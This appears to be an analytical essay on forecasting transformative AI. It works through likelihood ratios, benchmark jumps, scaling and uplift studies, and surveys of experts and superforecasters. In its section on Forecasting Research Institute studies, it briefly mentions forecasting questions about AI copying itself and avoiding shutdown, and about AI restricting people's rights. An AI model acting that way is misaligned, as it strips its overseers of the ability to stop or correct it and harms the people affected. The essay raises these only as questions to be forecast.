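Forecasters rarely state in advance how much an observation would change their minds. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil did this in the 2023 dialogue published by Habryka and colleagues, using a six-stage scenario that Kokotajlo had made up on the spot. For each stage, they gave their probabilities of AGI by 2027, assuming the scenario had come true up to that point. The numbers in brackets are the likelihood ratios implied by each change in probability.

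| Stage and its date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A bigger, better model than GPT-4 (early 2024) | 50% (1.0) | 28% (1.6) | 6% (1.0) |
| 2. The model becomes a popular general-purpose agent (mid-2024) | 65% (1.9) | 37% (1.5) | 12% (2.1) |
| 3. A bigger model again, which plays some unfamiliar games decently at the first try (early 2025) | 70% (1.3) | 50% (1.7) | 15% (1.3) |
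| 4. Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers say it doubles their productivity (mid-2025) | 90% (3.9) | 75% (3.0) | 30% (2.4) |
| 5. AI does nearly all the AI research at its parent company (early 2026) | 95% (2.1) | 87% (2.2) | 95% (44) |
| 6. Superintelligence (mid-2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each ratio compares how likely a stage is to happen on schedule if AGI arrives by 2027 with how likely it is if AGI takes longer, so it doesn't directly measure how much compute AGI needs. A bigger model in early 2024 might make AGI by 2027 more likely simply because companies are still spending heavily and finishing their training runs on time. Cotra's 1.6 could therefore reflect faster growth or shorter delays, even if her estimate of the compute AGI would need didn't change.

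Over the first four stages, the ratios multiply to 9 for Kokotajlo, 12 for Cotra and about 7 for Erdil. So they roughly agreed on how strong the evidence from those events would be, and differed mainly in their starting probabilities. The same evidence that would raise Kokotajlo's probability from 50% to 90% would raise Erdil's only to 30%.

The probabilities also show how surprised each forecaster would be by the next stage. By Bayes' rule, the chance a forecaster gives a stage can't be higher than their probability of AGI before that stage divided by their probability after it. After stage 4, Erdil can have given stage 5 a chance of at most 30 ÷ 95, or 32%. The limit is 86% for Cotra and 95% for Kokotajlo. Most of Kokotajlo's remaining updates were small because he already expected the next stage.

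Erdil's ratio of 44 depends on how he read the scenario's description of the AI as "basically doing all the work by itself". He took this to mean all the work of running an AI lab, and he found it hard to imagine an AI that could do that and still not be AGI. Cotra pointed out that an AI might do machine-learning research without being able to do everything else. Erdil replied that in that case he would raise his probability only a little, or perhaps not at all. His ratio for the same stage could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 44.

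Cotra spread her updates evenly because she found the whole story plausible and mostly wondered whether each stage would need more compute or more practical work than Kokotajlo allowed. The participants complained that the stages were ambiguous, and one doubted that anyone could tell whether they had happened. The fifth stage, at least, did not arrive on time, since Claude was still not doing any of Anthropic's research fully autonomously in August 2026.

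In later comments on the dialogue, Cotra said that progress on a set of AI agent benchmarks she had helped fund had led her to shorten her forecast substantially. The benchmark tasks take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and she had expected models to master them in two to three years. By early 2025, models were on course to do it in half that time.

But she had also expected a working AI assistant that could book flights and restaurants, and it hadn't appeared. She said that if she had seen both the assistant and the fast benchmark progress, her dates would have matched Kokotajlo's. How much the missing assistant matters depends on whether AGI by 2027 would have required one in 2024. Many people would say it would. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could reach AGI within a couple of years of having a popular assistant, so he saw the lack of one in 2024 as barely any evidence against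 AGI by 2027.

Erdil also shortened his forecast, from 40 years to 30, largely because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. He didn't shorten it further because AI's ability to act independently and stay coherent over long tasks had improved about as fast as he had predicted.

### A large jump with no compute figure

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model, released in November 2026, scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the gain large and important, and thought it alone showed that the model could do work that had been impossible for AI.

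Luck in the choice of projects can't explain a 20-point jump, because with 240 projects the standard error of the new score is only about 3 points. But Anthropic doesn't report the training compute for Fable 5.2, so we don't know how much extra compute the improvement took.

The log odds of the automation rate rose by 0.96 between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and would have to rise by another 4.95 for the rate to reach 99%. If the rate follows the same kind of S-shaped curve, the remaining distance is 5.2 times whatever the step in effective compute was between the two models. The last column uses the two slopes and the 10-point error from the worked example.

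| Assumed lead of Fable 5.2 over Opus 5.5 in effective compute (orders of magnitude) | Further distance to 99% on the index (orders of magnitude) | Likelihood ratio for the near threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.37 |

The jump is moderately good evidence for the near threshold if the lead was half an order of magnitude, but counts against it by 2.7 to 1 if the lead was a full order of magnitude. With the larger lead, a near threshold would imply a score of 59%, well above the actual 41.3%. A lead of a quarter of an order of magnitude wouldn't make the evidence overwhelming, because the near threshold would imply only 29% and the distant one 23%, so 41.3% would be a surprise under both.

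The whole period since October 2025 includes more accumulated growth. Over those roughly 13 months, the log odds rose by 3.3. At 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute, that is a slope of 2.7 per order of magnitude, much steeper than the near threshold's 1.67. At that slope, the probability would reach 99% after only 1.8 more orders of magnitude.

However, the agents' setup also improved. By the time Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, earlier in 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours per project, access to more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. The budget per project was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Some of the rise from 2.5% must have come from these changes.

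The starting score is also sensitive to the choice of tools. In the original tests by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.8% with one set of tools and 1.7% with another, a difference of about two projects. On the log-odds scale, this difference is nearly three-quarters as large as the jump from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2.

Picking out the most striking number after a release is also risky. Anthropic gives percentage scores for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on eleven benchmarks. Of these, the Remote Labor Index shows the second-largest gain in log odds, after a test of robot control. The median gain is 0.36, a little over a third of the Remote Labor Index gain, and the gain on one coding test is only 0.14. A forecaster who had chosen that coding test in advance would have judged the release fairly ordinary.

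Epoch AI's own tests are less encouraging. In October, Hong and colleagues found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on tasks Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong then tested six models, including Fable 5.2, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is compatible with a big improvement in freelance work, since a model can get much better and still fall short of a demanding standard.

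Even if the compute figure were known, forecasters could use the index to locate a threshold only for freelance projects, not for transformative AI. The index leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or working in a team, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work they excluded. Forecasters also can't easily combine the index with METR's trend. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer, so a time horizon can't summarise their performance on the index.

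## Observations that would separate a near threshold from a distant one

A new model usually differs from the last one in compute, algorithms, training data and tools, so we can't tell from its score how much the extra compute contributed. A better test would change only one of these, or look for something that is much more likely if the threshold is near. Researchers have at least a little data on some of the five tests below.

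### One recipe at several sizes

Suppose a developer trains several models with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, then tests them all on tasks that take people days or weeks. Any difference in success should then come from compute, so the developer can directly measure how steeply success changes with compute.

In the worked example, the thresholds are three and ten orders of magnitude away, and the log odds of success rise by 1.67 and 0.50 per order of magnitude, respectively. If the smallest model finishes 10% of the tasks, a model with a hundred times the compute should finish 76% with the near threshold and 23% with the distant one, a difference that even a rough benchmark could detect.

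The Llama and Qwen models that Whitfill and colleagues studied come closest to this design. They cover about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but none could do tasks nearly that long. The researchers also point out that their roughly straight line fits any theory with a constant slope, not just their own.

*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) applies one training method to models of three sizes and tests them on research questions that require many steps and tool use. Average accuracy was 20.4% with 1 billion parameters, 32.7% with 4 billion and 48.9% with 30 billion. The log odds rose by 1.32 from the smallest model to the largest.

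To get a slope from this, we need to know how much more compute the largest model took. The slope is 0.89 per order of magnitude if compute grew in proportion to parameters, but 0.45 if the training data grew by the same factor too. The largest model's label, 30B-A3B, indicates that it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it may have taken no more compute than the middle one.

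The slope may also depend on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on one class of easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of four. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which at the recent pace corresponds to about 1.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The two kinds of task will give different slopes if the factor grows as models improve, but not if it is the same for every model.

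### A slowdown in compute growth

If compute growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year, the effect on time horizons might show whether they have recently doubled every four months because the response curve is steep or because algorithmic progress is fast. A one-year horizon is 4.6 orders of magnitude away if the curve is steep, and 7.3 if algorithmic progress is fast.

| Doubling time of horizons | Steep curve (nearer threshold) | Fast algorithms (more distant threshold) |
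|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4 months | 4 months |
| After it, if algorithms keep their pace | 5.9 months | 5.0 months |
| After it, if algorithms slow in proportion | 9.3 months | 9.3 months |

If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, horizons grow 4.1-fold in the first year with the steep curve and 5.3-fold with the fast algorithms. That gap would take almost three years to reach a factor of two, which is about how far off METR thinks its horizon estimates could be. Some of that error affects all models equally and would cancel out, so the wait might be shorter. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill et al. assume, the test can't separate the two explanations.

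AI that does research could also make the result ambiguous. If the threshold is near, AI may already be doing enough research to keep algorithms improving when compute growth slows. Steady progress through a slowdown could therefore mean either that human researchers are finding better algorithms and the threshold is distant, or that AI is finding them and the threshold is near. To tell which, forecasters would need to measure how much AI speeds up research.

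Compute growth has not yet slowed for a sustained period, and OpenAI's projections imply that it won't before about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues have built a web app that converts any path of compute growth into a forecast of time horizons, so forecasters could record their predictions before the slowdown starts.

### The same uplift trial, repeated

In his METR research note, Kwa lists repeated uplift studies as one way to estimate how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Researchers who use the same design each time can measure the change between models even if they are unsure how useful AI was at the start.

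Studies usually compare people who have AI with people who don't. This design is becoming impractical because more and more developers refuse to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a forum post, suggests comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one.

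METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

To convert this into a slope, suppose Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast as they would be without AI. Fable 5 then makes them 3.6 times as fast. The excess over 1x grows from 1 to 2.6, which raises the log odds of automation by 0.96. This increase fits the near threshold if Fable 5 had about 0.6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than Opus 4.6, and the distant one if it had 1.9 more. If Opus 4.6 instead makes people four times as fast, the compute gaps are about 0.4 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

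The pilot used a single task, and speed gains on one script may not carry over to the rest of AI research. Results can also vary a lot between trials with different participants and tasks. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses METR's 2025 trial and estimates the range of results that repeat trials might produce if they varied as much as medical and economic trials do. Even with the same AI, the 95% range runs from a 55% fall in completion time to a 193% rise. A series of separate trials could therefore show a strong trend by chance. Randomly assigning both models within the same trial avoids much of this problem.

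Keeping the task fixed creates a different problem. The work people want to do changes as models improve, so after several generations the task may no longer resemble what researchers spend their time on.

Surveys are cheaper but less reliable. METR (2026) asked people the same question about three dates, which was how much AI increased the value of their work. The answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The excess over 1x doubled about every 7 months in the first year, but respondents expected the next doubling to take about 20 months. The first figure relies on memory and the last is a forecast, so the apparent slowdown may only reflect caution about the future.

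### Learning an unfamiliar kind of task

In the 2023 dialogue published by Habryka and colleagues, Erdil considered a video game test. Developers would train an AI on platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, then give it a first-person shooter, a type of game it had never seen. The AI would pass if it could play decently after about an hour of subjective experience.

Erdil said that seeing much better transfer in 2025 would probably move him substantially towards Cotra's view, and Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's dates. An overview at the top of the dialogue says such transfer would shorten everyone's forecasts, but the closing summary, which all three approved, says Kokotajlo didn't consider it a crux.

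Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much transfer an AI needs before it can speed up AI research. Cotra pointed out that human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah and can also run companies, while language models had nothing like that flexibility. But she thought an AI could be good at coding the way a grizzly bear is good at catching salmon, and could speed up research without being able to learn everything else. Kokotajlo agreed, and expected such an AI to speed up research quickly. Cotra thought the gaps in its abilities would cause many small problems, which might take larger models or more engineering to overcome.

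A pass would be much more informative than a failure. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of passing within a few years if the threshold is near and a 5% chance if it is distant. A pass would then be six times as likely with a near threshold as with a distant one, while a failure would be less than 1.4 times as likely with a distant threshold as with a near one. Cotra leaned slightly towards expecting no such transfer within a decade, even though she gave a 25% chance that AI could replace nearly all remote workers within three or four years.

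The result would depend on what the AI had already seen. Kokotajlo's scenario included a model that played some new games decently on the first try, and the participants asked how similar those games were to the ones it had trained on. A model could also have read thousands of guides to a game without ever playing it. Published results for leading models that rule this out are hard to find, because outsiders would need a detailed account of the training data.

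### Long research projects without human repair

Researchers could also give an AI system research projects that would take a person a month and count how many it finishes without anyone fixing its work. Kokotajlo argued in the dialogue that AI doesn't have to avoid mistakes as long as it notices them and recovers. Erdil expected the AI systems of the early 2030s to lose track of long chains of reasoning, struggle to debug complicated code and judge poorly which research directions were promising.

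These views imply different results as projects get longer. Suppose an AI gets through 90% of working days without needing human repair. If each day's failures are independent, it finishes about 12% of 20-day projects unaided. If it instead finishes 60% of them, it must be much more reliable on some projects than on others, or be correcting many of its own mistakes later. Success on short tasks can't show which of these is happening.

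METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask which results would change people's minds. In a pilot survey, they asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) for the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

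| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Success on month-long projects would shrink the gap between the superforecasters and the experts from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their forecast from 8% to 18%. That change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the experts' ratio is barely above 1.

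If AI outperformed humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, it would change neither group's views much, because many participants already expected this by 2027. One participant warned that developers would end up training their models for the test.

The sample was small, and some answers to the same question differed by several orders of magnitude. The question was also about faster progress, which can happen while the threshold for transformative AI is still far away. When the groups assumed a threefold speed-up, they still disagreed about extreme effects on society, such as global energy use doubling in a year.

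Results so far don't cover tasks that take a month. OpenAI's published success rates are for tasks of a few hours, and the agents finished fewer than half of them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) used a new test called InnovationEval and concluded from early evidence that AI can't yet automate AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

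### The missing compute figures

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train their leading models. Outsiders can see how capability changes over time, but they usually have to guess how much of the change came from compute.

Suppose the log odds of automation rise by 1.8 a year. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the log odds rise by about 1.6 per order of magnitude of effective compute. If it grows 170-fold a year, they rise half as much per order of magnitude, and the threshold is twice as many orders of magnitude away. Physical compute figures would rule out some combinations of growth rate and slope, but forecasters would still have to estimate algorithmic progress.

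Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute by combining its tax filings with estimates from Epoch AI. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how much of the time they were running. They think the result is roughly accurate, and a constant error wouldn't affect the growth rate. But if their compute estimates were too low for early years and too high for later ones, they would have overestimated growth.

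Companies could make the first test possible by publishing the ratios of training compute between several models trained with the same recipe, along with each model's score on long tasks. That would be enough to estimate the slope without revealing the absolute amounts of compute.

Companies might not want to share even that, judging by how much Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. More disclosure also might not settle the question, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

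### Questions that would move disagreeing forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for near-term questions whose answers would reduce disagreement about AI risk. These studies are about catastrophe rather than the date of transformative AI, so their numbers don't apply directly here. But they show how hard it is to find an observation that resolves a long-standing disagreement.

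Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants looked for questions, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030, whose answers would change their forecasts the most.

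One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%. Progress in many other AI capabilities and near-term economic effects mattered less. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, so a lot of their disagreement was about what would happen after that.

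The 5% figure isn't directly comparable with the much larger effect in METR's pilot. METR measured the effect assuming that AI had succeeded at month-long projects, while Rosenberg and his co-authors averaged over both possible answers, weighted by how likely each was. In their example, someone's 25% forecast would fall to 6.2% after one answer but rise only to 29.7% after the other. The first answer has a 20% chance, so the person would usually make the smaller change.

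In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters to find better questions. They wrote 75 questions based on the interviews and asked 8 superforecasters how each answer would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites.

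The questions were far from decisive. The best question for 2030, about AI systems restricting large numbers of people's rights or access to services, provided 3.55% of the maximum possible information. A question about revenue from deep learning provided 1.68%, and none of the popular questions provided more than 0.28%.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then asked them again nine months later, after new evidence had arrived. Their ratings rose slightly on average, but 74% of the forecasters stayed within one level of their first answer.

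In the second survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. At a doubling time of four months, an eight-hour horizon would come less than six months later, but the median expert expected it in 2030. An error like that is a good reason to revise the expected growth rate, but it is much weaker evidence about how long a horizon transformative AI would need.

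Another year of data could leave forecasters less certain about when the Automated Coder will arrive if the results pointed to later dates. One reason the AI Futures Project gives is that compute and the research workforce grow more slowly in the later years of its model, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed produces a wider range of dates.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a wait of 3 years and a 20% chance to a wait of 13, for a standard deviation of 4 years. There is a 25% chance of a disappointing year, which would lower the 80% to 50% and raise the standard deviation to 5 years. Otherwise, the 80% would rise to 90% and the standard deviation would fall to 3 years. On average, the variance would fall from 16 to 13, but a disappointing year would leave the forecaster less certain than before.
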